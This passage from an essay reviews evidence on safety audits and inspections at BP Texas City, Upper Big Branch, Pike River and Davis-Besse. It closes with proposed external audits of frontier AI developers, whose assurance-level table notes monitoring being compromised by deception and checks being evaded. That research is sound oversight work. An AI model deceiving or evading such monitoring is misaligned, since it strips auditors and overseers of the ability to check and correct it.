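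Other evidence did set Texas City apart. In August 2004, its process safety manager calculated that the refinery accounted for 45% of BP's refining losses from process safety accidents over five years, and over 90% of those so far that year. The refinery's size and complexity may explain some of this. But it also ranked 79th of 82 US refineries for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is fit to run. If the ranking were unrelated to danger, a refinery would have about a 5% chance of being in the bottom four. Investigators chose this statistic after the explosion, so it is weaker evidence than the 5% suggests. The loss figures don't have that problem, because the manager calculated them seven months before the explosion.

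There is much less comparison data for Deepwater Horizon. Whether a backlog of 390 jobs is alarming depends on how large the backlogs were on similar rigs.

Hindsight therefore explains why some of the audit findings at Texas City look so ominous, but it does not account for all of the warnings. BP itself recognized that the refinery stood out, and a September 2004 presentation to its refining leaders classed it as high risk. The warning apparently weakened as it moved up the company, because BP combined the results of different refineries before reporting them. The refining and marketing division's 2004 report to BP's chief executive described "real advancements" in safety and did not mention the three deaths at Texas City that year.

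## Government inspection before two mine explosions and the Davis-Besse corrosion

Government inspectors can order a company to act, unlike the auditors and consultants who warned BP about Texas City. At the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, inspectors ordered miners out of parts of the mine dozens of times in the 15 months before it exploded on April 5, 2010. The explosion killed 29 miners, making it the deadliest US coal mine disaster in nearly 40 years.

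The mine belonged to a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) both regulated the mine and investigated the disaster. MSHA's accident investigators describe three stages:

1. The shearer, a machine that cuts coal along a wide face, had worn bits and seven missing water nozzles. The bits probably made hot streaks on sandstone, which ignited a little methane.
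2. The flame reached a larger pocket of methane, which had collected because a roof fall restricted the flow of air. The company had installed only one of the two rows of extra roof supports that its approved plan required.
3. The methane explosion set off coal dust, which carried the explosion through the mine. The company had let the dust build up and had not spread enough rock dust, the powdered stone that keeps coal dust from burning.

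Inspectors check bits, water sprays, roof supports and dust, so these hazards were within the scope of an ordinary inspection.

### 2,682 hours of inspection

US law requires inspectors to examine every underground mine in full at least four times a year. MSHA (2012) reviewed its own conduct at Upper Big Branch over the 18 months before the explosion. Its staff spent 2,682 hours on inspections there, including six full and 46 spot inspections. They issued 692 citations and orders, and the agency proposed more than $1.3 million in penalties.

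The mine's record worsened in 2009, when inspectors issued 517 citations and orders, up from 197 the year before. These included 49 orders to withdraw miners from an area because of an "unwarrantable failure", a legal term for a violation involving more than ordinary negligence. Inspectors had issued 24 such orders there in the previous nine years.

MSHA also compared the mine with other longwall mines, which use the same method of mining:

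| October 2009 to March 2010 | Upper Big Branch | Other longwall mines in the district | All other US longwall mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per 100 inspection hours | 19.6 | 15.8 | 12.7 |
| "Significant and substantial" violations per 100 hours | 5.4 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Unwarrantable failures per 100 hours | 1.38 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Violations with high negligence or reckless disregard | 11.3% | 2.0% | 5.3% |

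Upper Big Branch had more violations than average, but not dramatically more. It stood out mainly for its rate of unwarrantable failures, violations that reflect inspectors' judgment of managers' conduct, which was nine times the average. That rate implies about 13 such violations in six months, compared with one or two at an average longwall mine over the same number of inspection hours, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

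This is unusually good evidence that inspectors had recognized a dangerous mine, because they recorded their judgments before the explosion and judged mines that didn't explode in the same way. The table gives only averages, so a few other mines may have had similar rates. But in fiscal year 2009, Upper Big Branch received more citations and orders for unwarrantable failures than any other mine in the country.

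### The sanction for repeat violators

A 1977 law gave MSHA a stronger sanction for mines with a "pattern of violations". Once a mine receives notice of such a pattern, any significant and substantial violation in the next 90 days brings an order to withdraw miners from the affected area. Further violations of this kind bring more orders until an inspection of the whole mine finds no such violations.

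Upper Big Branch came close to this sanction in 2007. Over two years it had averaged 11.6 significant and substantial violations per 100 inspection hours, compared with 6.19 for all underground coal mines. MSHA gave it the first three months of 2008 to cut the rate by 30%, and the rate fell to 5.7. At the old rate, inspectors would have found about 33 violations in those months instead of 16, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, the mine had to meet the target for only that quarter to avoid the sanction.

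MSHA screened mines again in 2009, using violations up to the end of August. A software error left out eight of Upper Big Branch's citations, and nobody noticed until a week after the explosion. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2010) audited the screening process because of concerns about this error and the mine's record. If those citations had been counted, the mine would have been on the list of potential offenders, unless MSHA had found mitigating circumstances.

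The error may not have mattered much. Under the 2007 procedure, a place on the list would have given the mine a warning and another chance to improve. Its rate of significant and substantial violations in the six months before the explosion was 5.4, slightly lower than when it avoided the full sanction in 2008. According to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, no mine had received that sanction in the 32 years since Congress created it. MSHA first used it in April 2011, against two mines.

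District staff also failed to send eight violations of the mine's ventilation plan to headquarters for review as "flagrant", a category with fines of up to $220,000 each. Larger fines might not have changed much, however. Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, found that higher penalties alone did not make US mines safer from 2004 to 2009, although more frequent inspections at those penalties reduced accidents.

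### What the company hid and what inspectors missed

Massey's staff warned miners underground whenever inspectors arrived, which gave them time to fix or hide violations. They also changed the ventilation in areas that inspectors planned to visit. In 2011 a federal court convicted the mine's former head of security of lying to investigators about the warnings.

The company kept an official examination book, which inspectors could read and which by law had to list every hazard. Managers recorded some hazards, including the removal of water sprays from the shearer, only in internal production and maintenance books. Miners feared losing their jobs if they complained, and MSHA received no complaint about conditions underground for about four years. The company also left injuries out of its reports. An audit after the explosion raised the mine's recorded rate of injuries involving lost or restricted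 workdays by 89% for 2008 and 76% for 2009.

Inspectors also missed problems that had not been concealed. In the four months before the explosion, the official books contained hundreds of entries showing how long hazards had gone uncorrected, but inspectors did not use them effectively. After December 2009, inspectors walked the passage beside the longwall four times without citing the missing roof supports. They also followed outdated procedures for sampling rock dust, and in older parts of the mine they judged the dust by eye, a method that studies had shown to be unreliable.

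MSHA partly blames its inspectors' inexperience. The lead inspectors at the mine had worked for the agency for an average of 30 months, and its written instructions to coal inspectors ran to more than 4,500 pages. The agency also concludes that the bits wore out and the sprays went missing after inspectors last examined the shearer on March 23, so even an expert could not have caught every fault.

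The most specific warning came in 2004, six years before the explosion, when MSHA's engineers investigated a release of methane through cracks in the mine floor and suggested ways to control future releases. The MSHA district never required the company to add these measures to its ventilation plan. By 2009 the officials who knew about the problem had moved to other jobs, and their successors, unaware of it, approved a new plan. The accident investigators believe that the methane that ignited in 2010 came from the same fault zone as the 2004 release.

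MSHA's internal review found no evidence that the agency's failures caused the Upper Big Branch explosion. The agency has an interest in that conclusion, though it published the failures in detail. The case shows several ways a disaster can follow an audit. Inspectors found serious faults that the company didn't properly fix, missed others that were in plain view, and never saw some that the company hid.

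### Thin oversight at Pike River

On November 19, 2010, a methane explosion at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand also killed 29 people. The only access to the workings was a tunnel 2.3 kilometers long, according to the *Commission's Report* of the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy.

Government oversight was much weaker at Pike River than at Upper Big Branch. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy found that the Department of Labour, which regulated the mine, "didn't have focus, capacity or strategies" to oversee it properly, according to World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented*. The commission also found that New Zealand's mine safety laws and their administration had fallen behind those of Queensland and New South Wales. Pike River therefore provides little evidence on whether thorough inspectors can recognize a dangerous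 mine.

Fastmarkets' *Pike River tragedy caused by poor management* reports that workers and deputies, the underground supervisors, gave numerous warnings of a potential catastrophe that nobody heeded. The commission concluded that the company had not finished building the systems it needed to mine coal safely and that it should have stopped mining until it could manage the risks.

Little of this reached the directors. Barrett's *'Horrified' Pike chairman admits failures* reports that the former chairman, John Dow, did not know that staff had bypassed safety devices or that methane had frequently exceeded 5%, about the concentration at which it becomes explosive in air. Dow said he had expected managers to report such problems at monthly meetings. Four days before the explosion, the mine manager told the board that methane was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem, according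 to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*. Nobody told the directors about a July 2010 insurance survey of the mine either.

Like Occidental's managers before Piper Alpha, the directors took a lack of bad news as good news. The directors could have asked to see the methane readings. At Upper Big Branch, by contrast, the company's managers received hundreds of citations, so more information would probably not have helped.

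The commission wrote that all explosions ultimately result from a failure of the organization's safety management system. This may be true, but it makes a finding of system failure less useful for prediction, because investigators who hold this view will reach that finding after every explosion, whether or not an auditor could have seen the failure beforehand.

### Do past violations predict mine accidents?

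Mining is a good test of whether inspection results predict accidents, because US inspectors visit every mine several times a year and mines must report every injury. Morantz, Glickman and colleagues (2012), in *Designing a Pilot Program for Strategic Mine Safety and Health Improvements*, used these records to forecast which mines would have injuries. They started with about 300 possible predictors, including violations, past injuries and mine characteristics, and kept the most useful 20 to 30. They then forecast injuries for the last quarter of 2010, using a model built without that quarter's data.

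The benchmark was each mine's average over the previous four quarters. A model that predicted the number of injuries beat this benchmark at identifying coal mines with at least one injury when it flagged between 75 and 1,200 of the 1,238 mines. This is limited evidence that the model can identify unsafe mines, because a large mine will usually have more injuries than a small one even if it is safer. A model that predicted injury rates did better than its benchmark in some cases and worse in others.

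The model of rates did worse than chance for deaths. Morantz and colleagues think this was probably a statistical accident, since only 18 of 1,560 coal mines had a death that quarter.

In *Temporal machine learning for predicting accidents and violations in the mining industry*, Kelley and Roghanchi (2026) tried to predict which kinds of accident and violation each mine would have in the next quarter. They trained neural networks on sequences of accidents, injuries and violations from 2010 to 2024. They scored the forecasts with F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that is high only if the model catches most of the events and most of its alarms are correct.

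In underground coal mines, the best model scored 0.74 for a common type of violation but only 0.48 for machinery accidents, partly because the accidents are rare. They happened in 3% to 9% of the mine-quarters in the data, so a model that always predicted an accident would score between 0.06 and 0.17. A model that always predicted the violation would score between 0.41 and 0.53. Compared with these baselines, the accident model improved more than the violation model did.

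The results were much worse across other kinds of mines. Kelley and Roghanchi tested the ten most common accident types in each of six groups of mines, 60 tests in all. The model both caught more than half of the accidents and gave more correct alarms than false ones in only two tests, and it did neither in 44. For violations, it did both in 12 of 60 tests and neither in 24.

These studies show that mine records help somewhat to predict future injuries, but not how much violations add to the prediction, because both models also used past injuries. Researchers could measure this by adding violations to a model that already includes past injuries and mine size. They could separately test unwarrantable failures, the measure that set Upper Big Branch apart. These tests would still understate inspectors' skill if inspections prevent accidents, as the randomized studies of workplace inspections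 suggest they do.

Neither study tests whether violations predict explosions, because explosions are far too rare for such a test. Injury reports may also be least reliable at the worst mines. A model trained on the injury figures Massey originally reported would have underestimated the danger at Upper Big Branch.

### The cavity at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to a major accident in 2002, though no one was hurt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which stations inspectors permanently at every US nuclear power plant, had given Davis-Besse good ratings throughout the years when the danger was growing.

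A reactor's fuel sits inside a thick steel vessel full of hot, pressurized water. At Davis-Besse, the vessel's head was a steel cap about six inches thick, with 69 tubes, called nozzles, passing through it. The water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode steel. Some of the nozzles cracked, and the leaking acid corroded a cavity the size of a pineapple through the head. There, only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

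*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, examines why the NRC missed the corrosion, which had continued for at least four years. Since April 2000, the NRC had rated plants by combining its inspection findings with performance indicators that the plants reported themselves. It gave each result a color, from green for acceptable through white and yellow to red. Davis-Besse had received only green. Under the earlier rating system, the NRC had also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer.

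The plant nevertheless showed several signs of a leak:

| Sign | Earlier level | Before the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified leakage of reactor water | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute after a repair in 1999 |
| Boric acid in the building's air coolers | Staff seldom had to clean them | Staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 |
| Filters in the radiation monitors | Staff changed them about once a month | Boric acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002 |

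The plant's unidentified leakage had at least doubled but was still well within the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute. Comparing the leakage with the plant's own past levels would have raised more concern than comparing it with the limit. Under the new rating system, inspection reports also left out issues the agency considered minor, so the leakage no longer appeared in them.

A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he showed one of the NRC's resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-colored boric acid on the vessel head. The inspector did not remember it, but said he would not have understood its significance and would have assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head. FirstEnergy recorded that it had cleaned the head, but it had not removed all the acid. For more than a decade, mainly because of cost, the company had also put off a modification that would have made the head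 easier to inspect.

The plant's good reputation made the problem harder to find. The NRC sent fewer inspectors to plants it considered good performers and spent less time on those plants in its assessment meetings. Fewer inspections produce fewer findings, which helps a plant keep its good reputation. Staff vacancies and troubled plants elsewhere in the region further reduced the attention Davis-Besse received. The agency's inspector general found that senior regional managers were largely unaware of the repeated reports of boric acid.

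*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC booklet on the lessons of the incident, reports that in 1993 the industry judged this type of corrosion unlikely to severely damage a vessel head because staff would notice a leaking nozzle first. The NRC agreed. At Davis-Besse, staff noticed many signs of leakage but did not trace them to the nozzles.

### The postponed inspection

After another plant found large cracks in its nozzles in 2001, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse shut down for refueling at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise. The shutdown began on February 16, according to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, and workers found the cavity in March.

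The inspector general concluded that NRC staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern about the cost to FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman sharply criticized that conclusion, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*.

GAO was more cautious about the motive but also criticized the decision. The NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, so it used its guidance on license changes. It did not always follow that guidance and barely documented its reasoning. GAO therefore could not judge whether the decision was reasonable. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the accident risk, and even the NRC's estimate was above the level it normally accepted.

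The delay could have been disastrous. The NRC later estimated that the head might have lasted 2 to 13 months after February 16. If FirstEnergy had kept to its original date, it would have shut down the reactor only about two weeks before the earliest estimated failure.

The NRC deserves some credit because it requested the nozzle inspections that led to the discovery. This targeted check of one physical component revealed corrosion that the ratings had not reflected. Davis-Besse was mostly a case of wrongful approval, since NRC staff had access to strong evidence of a leak. Concealment may have contributed, because FirstEnergy's records overstated how well it had cleaned the reactor head. GAO did not examine the company's role because the Justice Department and the NRC were still investigating it.

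### Changes to nuclear oversight

The NRC required more thorough examinations of vessel heads, trained its inspectors on boric acid and cracking, and revised its guidance on following up problems. It let Davis-Besse restart in March 2004, after two years of closer oversight. The costs to FirstEnergy were about $640 million. As a condition of the restart, the NRC required an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture every year for five years, because it had found that the company put production ahead of safety.

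By then the NRC had completed fewer than half of its planned changes. GAO thought that severe corrosion of a vessel head was unlikely to recur soon but that a different problem could still go unnoticed. It recommended that the NRC develop specific guidance on when to shut down a plant and a way to detect early signs of declining safety. The NRC rejected both, saying that its shutdown guidance was sufficient and that looking for early signs of decline would involve it in managing plants. GAO replied that the NRC could analyze changes in a plant's performance without telling its managers what to do. That seems right, because the NRC already had data showing the rise in leakage at Davis-Besse.

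One green-rated plant with a hole in its reactor head is not enough to show that the ratings are useless. Showing this would mean checking whether plants with worse colors have more trouble later. Events as serious as the corrosion are rare (GAO describes it as the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979), so researchers would have to use lesser events, such as leaks and equipment failures. Some of those events already help determine the colors, so researchers should test the inspectors' findings separately, as with South Africa's star ratings.

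## What auditors look at and what their findings change

Some researchers have watched audits, interviewed the people involved and read the findings to learn what auditors do during a visit and what a company does with their report, which statistics on audits and accidents don't show. Their studies are small, but they help explain how a site can get good audit results while it becomes more dangerous.

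### Corrections on paper

In *Audit masquerade*, published in *Safety Science* in 2024, Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 corrective actions from audits. The connection between audits and physical safety improvements was weak, according to The Safety of Work, a podcast that interviewed Hutchinson. His answer to whether audits improve safety was "Possibly, but it depends," and he said some audits were "very poorly calibrated" to exploring day-to-day work and its risks.

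A correction that changes only a document can still be important. The Longford gas plant, for example, needed a written procedure for a loss of warm oil. Corrections also differ in value, since replacing one corroded valve may do more for safety than revising 20 forms. The mix of corrections is therefore better evidence of what auditors pay attention to than of how much they improve safety. To learn which hazards they missed, someone would have to check the same sites again, as engineers did in Gujarat.

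Written findings may also leave out some of what auditors saw. ISHN's *What if OSHA asks for your audits*, a trade magazine article from around 1999, reports that large US companies worded their findings vaguely because OSHA inspectors might demand to see them. One company said it destroyed the findings as soon as it had a plan to correct the problems. Anyone who studied only the surviving reports from such companies would underestimate how much their auditors noticed.

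Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, took a different approach. They searched 44 major accident reports for statements about what a better audit could have achieved, and sorted the failures into four groups:

- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was.
- Known problems got worse without an adequate response.
- People were confused about the audit's purpose and scope.
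- Auditors overlooked critical hazards, either because they concentrated on paperwork or because they missed a threat while praising the site.

The researchers describe an audit as "failing silently" when it misses a threat while praising the site, as the 1998 audit at Longford did. The study can't show how often audits fail, because all 44 reports concern accidents and contain investigators' opinions about what could have happened instead.

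### Detectors that passed because they existed

On November 15, 2014, a release of toxic gas killed four workers at an insecticide plant. *Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits* (Gyenes, 2021) reports that outside auditors had approved the plant's gas detectors in 2007 only because the plant had them. The detectors sounded an alarm only above the exposure limit, and the plant had no good way to pass the warning on to workers. An auditor could have found both problems by comparing the alarm setting with the limit and asking who would hear the alarm.

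Investigators noted that outside auditors for the Responsible Care program had little time to analyze important matters. But the plant's process safety audits between 2012 and 2014 lasted five times as long, and they did not lead it to fix the deficiencies that contributed to the accident. So BP's plan to give its auditors ten days on site instead of a week may achieve little unless they spend the extra days testing whether things work.

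In *The process safety audit*, Allford quotes a similar criticism from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The agency said that before the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot, auditors had checked whether a safety system was in place, but not whether it was any good or whether people used it.

### Three audits in Norway

In *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, Bjelle and Sydnes examined how three Norwegian companies prepared for emergencies such as fires and toxic leaks. Bjelle watched the Norwegian Industrial Safety Organisation (NSO) audit each company, and interviewed ten employees and three auditors.

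The companies relied mostly on experience. New workers learned from older colleagues instead of manuals, and after an evacuation the response teams improvised. Two of the companies had no relevant contingency plan, and the third could not prove that it had updated its plan within the past year. The auditor read documents, inspected the site and interviewed staff, but spent most of the interview time with managers, discussing mainly the documents. None of the audits included a live emergency exercise.

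Senior managers at two of the companies admitted they had previously shown auditors false documents, such as contingency plans. One said of emergencies that "it is not the papers that are to save us". These admissions are credible because they were embarrassing, but they don't show how common the practice is. In Hedlund's South African survey, most respondents thought their company could not hide a sensitive safety issue from an auditor.

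Bjelle and Sydnes conclude that the audits were a poor fit for companies that managed safety through experience. That description seems accurate, but the auditors may still have been right to insist on a plan. Experience had not been enough at Longford, and although staff at these companies said they felt prepared, nobody tested whether they were.

NSO's auditors also seem to have looked at more than plans. In 2015, 29% of their findings nationally concerned emergency exercises, compared with 15% for contingency plans and 15% for risk assessments, though some of the findings on exercises may have been about missing records.

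The share of audits with at least one finding rose from about half in 2015 to 78% over most of 2016. Companies are unlikely to have become that much worse in a year. The auditors may have become stricter or visited different companies, and either change would make the results a poor measure of whether Norwegian industry was improving.

NSO has the data for a better test. Companies reported using their emergency teams in 848 incidents in 2015 and said the teams had reduced the harm in 565 of them. Researchers could check whether companies with fewer audit findings handled their incidents better, preferably with someone other than the company judging the response.

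Blewett and O'Keeffe criticized Australian audits on similar grounds in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011). According to Allford, they found paperwork for its own sake, problems with reducing safety to a score, and auditors who lacked independence or competence. The title overstates the case a little, because managers can act on an audit finding.

### Why auditors end up checking paperwork

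Michael Power, an accounting professor, gives the best-known explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). Judging whether an organization does complicated work well takes time and expertise, so auditors check whether it has a system for controlling the work. The organization then produces the records the auditors need, whether or not those records improve the work. *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits* (Le Coze and Dupré, 2012) quotes him as saying that such an audit "provides assurance about systems element and little else".

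If Power is right, auditing should improve what auditors can easily see more than it improves the work itself. For example, if auditors start checking the alarm-test records at the bleach plant, the share of tests done on schedule should rise, but the share of alarms that work should barely change. If the share of working alarms rose just as much, that would be evidence against his view.

The hospital studies mostly fit Power's argument, since accreditation improved compliance more reliably than survival. The American study of certified workplaces fits less well, because certification appeared to reduce injuries.

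In work based largely on shipping, the Norwegian researcher Kristine Størkersen found that regulators had replaced inspections of quality with audits of whether a safety management system existed and was in use. Shipping companies bought standardized systems that were easy to audit but too complex for coastal vessels. She calls it "auditism" when the idea of audits shapes how people organize, perform and talk about their work. Crews have to document their work as well as do it, which can make a ship more dangerous if it takes the captain's attention away from sailing.

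Some captains handle the paperwork themselves so that their crews can concentrate on the ship. If crews without paperwork had as many accidents as other crews, that would be evidence against Størkersen's claim. But captains who do this may be better captains in general, so a shipping company would learn more by choosing at random which vessels get a simpler system.

Le Coze and Dupré think the problem is that auditors examine each part of a safety management system separately, which they call the "drawer effect". They spent several days at one site of an international company, which sent two or three auditors there for two or three days at a time. The site had a new director, a younger safety manager in place of an experienced one, and new policies on subcontracting, training and hiring. The audits covered none of these changes, but managers at headquarters still used audit results to rank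 sites and set safety strategy.

On Piper Alpha, for example, an auditor might have found minor faults in the permits, the shift handovers and the testing of safety valves, and rated each as tolerable. The disaster happened because these faults combined at a single pump on the same night.

Le Coze and Dupré don't show that the changes they noticed made the site more dangerous, and many safe sites also get new managers. Longford is a partial counterexample, because an auditor could have found that the hazard study was missing with a single check. A company with many sites could check whether combinations of changes, such as a new safety manager and a new contractor in the same year, predict leaks better than the separate audit scores do. If they didn't, auditors would have less reason to worry about interactions.

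Formal audits may also suit some organizations better than others. Le Coze and Dupré cite a study by Chaplin and Hale of the International Safety Rating System at a petrochemical company. Chaplin and Hale were fairly positive about the system, but suggested that it would work less well in organizations that constantly improvise or are too small to need everything in writing. That fits the Canadian results, in which audits of small firms had little relationship with injuries.

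### The practitioners' case for audits

People who run audits in hazardous industries accept much of this criticism but want to improve audits rather than abolish them. In a shorter paper with the same main title, Allford (2014) argues that audits are good at identifying sites that ignore outside ideas, care only about compliance, or have let a temporary way of running the plant become permanent. This is plausible because an outsider may notice what staff have stopped noticing, such as the unsigned permits on Piper Alpha.

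Allford works for the European Process Safety Centre, an industry body. It surveyed its members, all large multinationals, about their audits. He also reports that new site managers increasingly ask for an audit when they take over. They may want help finding problems or a record of the problems they inherited, and either motive suggests they expect auditors to find something.

The engineers and safety managers whom Le Coze and Dupré interviewed complained that auditors checked pedestrian crossings when they should have been checking process sensors. Many preferred "cross auditing" by someone with the same job at another of the company's sites, who would know where to look. More than half of the companies in Allford's survey used only auditors from their other sites. This can make auditors insular, as it did at BP before the Texas City explosion, so Allford suggests that companies compare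 their auditing methods with their peers'.

The centre's members think outside audits achieve little in the long run unless the site continuously assesses itself. But the people at a site can also deceive themselves, as those at Occidental did about its permits.

Allford calls following up and closing findings the most problematic area, and Texas City's open findings also suggest this. In *Problems in dealing with problems*, Hald, Gillespie and Reader (2025) argue that researchers have explained how an organization's culture causes problems, but have explained less well how it prevents people from correcting them. Gyenes advises managers to check whether each correction meets the intent of the recommendation, and to be suspicious of reports with only positive findings.

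She also proposes an audit every five years, so that some of the people involved in the previous audit are still there. Five years seems too long for a hazardous plant, where managers and equipment can change a great deal even in the three years that US rules allow between compliance audits.

Companies can also use accident records to decide what to audit. ConocoPhillips' *Data insight and action using analytics to improve HSE audits* describes how the oil company combined its incident and audit data in 2019 and found that the number of lifting incidents did not match the number of audit findings about lifting. This is an easy way to notice that auditors are focusing on the wrong hazards. It works only for hazards that cause frequent incidents, though, so it would not have pointed auditors to the cold heat exchanger at Longford.

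### Would other methods find more?

Critics and practitioners largely agree on what auditors should do differently. According to Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, Hutchinson and colleagues recommend a range of audits on specific themes, in which auditors compare the documents with what workers do. Others want more surprise visits and more tests of physical safeguards. There is little direct evidence on how much more these methods would find.

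One company in Allford's survey gives its sites only 24 hours' notice of some audits, but he has no figures on whether this reveals more problems. In the Danish hospital trial, surprise visits made no significant difference. The engineers who visited plants unannounced in Gujarat found far more violations than the auditors had reported, but they were also independent of the plants, so surprise may not have been the reason.

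All but one of the surveyed companies already use interviews with front-line staff. Confidentiality may matter more than the number of interviews. The Norwegian managers told a researcher about false documents they had shown auditors, and the workers on Deepwater Horizon described their fear of reprisals in a confidential survey.

The best example of a physical check is the nozzle inspection that led to the discovery of the cavity at Davis-Besse. But it was a response to cracks at another plant, so it doesn't show that auditors who tested a few safeguards at random would often find something so serious. Most of the companies in Allford's survey let auditors choose what to sample. An experienced auditor can use this freedom to check where problems are likely, but a random sample gives a fairer comparison between sites. Neither method works well for rare activities such as startups, which auditors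 may have to judge from records.

An experiment could settle some of this much faster than waiting for disasters. NSO's auditors recorded 291 findings in 262 inspections in 2015, or about 1.1 per visit. If NSO chose at random which visits to announce, it would need roughly 400 visits, or about a year and a half of inspections, to detect a 50% increase in findings per visit with the same significance and power as in the earlier examples. This estimate allows for findings clustering at certain companies. Independent engineers would also have to grade how dangerous each finding was, without knowing which visits had been announced. Otherwise a method that produced many trivial findings would look better than one that found a single disabled alarm.

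## What the evidence implies for auditing AI developers

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models will soon have outside auditors too. On December 3, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal safety controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It is also unclear whether the auditors will examine the models, the companies' management or both.

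Illinois has gone further with a law that the governor signed in July 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 1, 2028, developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. According to WSGR Data Advisor, developers must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what they publish. They then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

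### What auditors would examine

The most detailed proposal for such audits comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain business if developers adopt the proposal.

They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behavior; theft of or tampering with models and data; and social harms, such as emotional dependence on AI. For each kind, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

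Auditors would examine the whole company because a developer has many models, including some the public never sees. An audit of only the best-known product could correctly find it well controlled while leaving a riskier internal model unexamined. The auditors would also look at who makes decisions about safety and at how the company uses its computing hardware, which could reveal undisclosed training runs.

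Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is:

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
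| AAL-2 | Months | Parts of the models' inner workings, incident records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

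They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A few outside reviews have already reached AAL-1, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The first audits will therefore rely heavily on the developers' honesty. An AAL-1 team would probably not have caught the managers at Upper Big Branch, who kept hazards out of the official books.

The proposal borrows from several industries. Food producers test at several stages, so that one test can catch what another missed. Aviation shows the value of learning from near misses and the danger of letting manufacturers certify themselves. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems, and AI auditors would similarly attack models. Financial auditing provides rules on conflicts of interest and the idea of a body that inspects the auditors.

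These are mostly lessons about how to organize audits, not evidence that audits prevent disasters. Aviation's good safety record, for example, reflects many overlapping safeguards besides audits.

### How AI developers differ from industrial plants

AI has very few leading developers and no record of catastrophes to compare with audit results. If ten developers each go three years without a catastrophe, the rule of three applied to those 30 developer-years excludes only yearly rates above about 10% per developer. At a 10% rate, the ten developers would together average one catastrophe a year. Excluding rates above 1% would take 30 years without a catastrophe at any of the ten.

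Even the 10% limit depends on the risk staying constant, which is a poor assumption for AI. A refinery changes slowly, so its record over the last three years is some guide to the next three. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period, and a clean record with weaker models is little evidence that stronger ones will be safe.

Audit results will also go out of date quickly. Bank examiners' ratings became less useful than public accounts after about two quarters, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, for example if the company gives a model access to a new tool or relaxes a filter. They suggest that auditors should list the conditions each finding depends on, and that the finding should lapse when those conditions change. An annual audit like Illinois's suits governance and security procedures, which change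 more slowly than models.

People also disagree about the hazards of AI. At the bleach plant, everyone knows that chlorine is dangerous and roughly how it could escape. The Illinois law focuses on incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, crimes committed by AI without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control. An auditor who followed it would have no reason to examine emotional dependence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledged that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Hazards outside the audit's scope are therefore a bigger concern at an AI developer than at a plant.

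Auditors of AI developers have no settled standard to apply. The Illinois audit tests compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). That section lists the subjects a framework must cover, but each developer writes its own framework. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following its own undemanding rules, just as a company could to get an ISO 45001 certificate.

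AI is easier to audit than a refinery in one respect. Testers can attack a copy of a model thousands of times to see whether its safeguards work, but auditors can't deliberately cause a refinery explosion to test the safeguards there.

### Which industrial findings carry over

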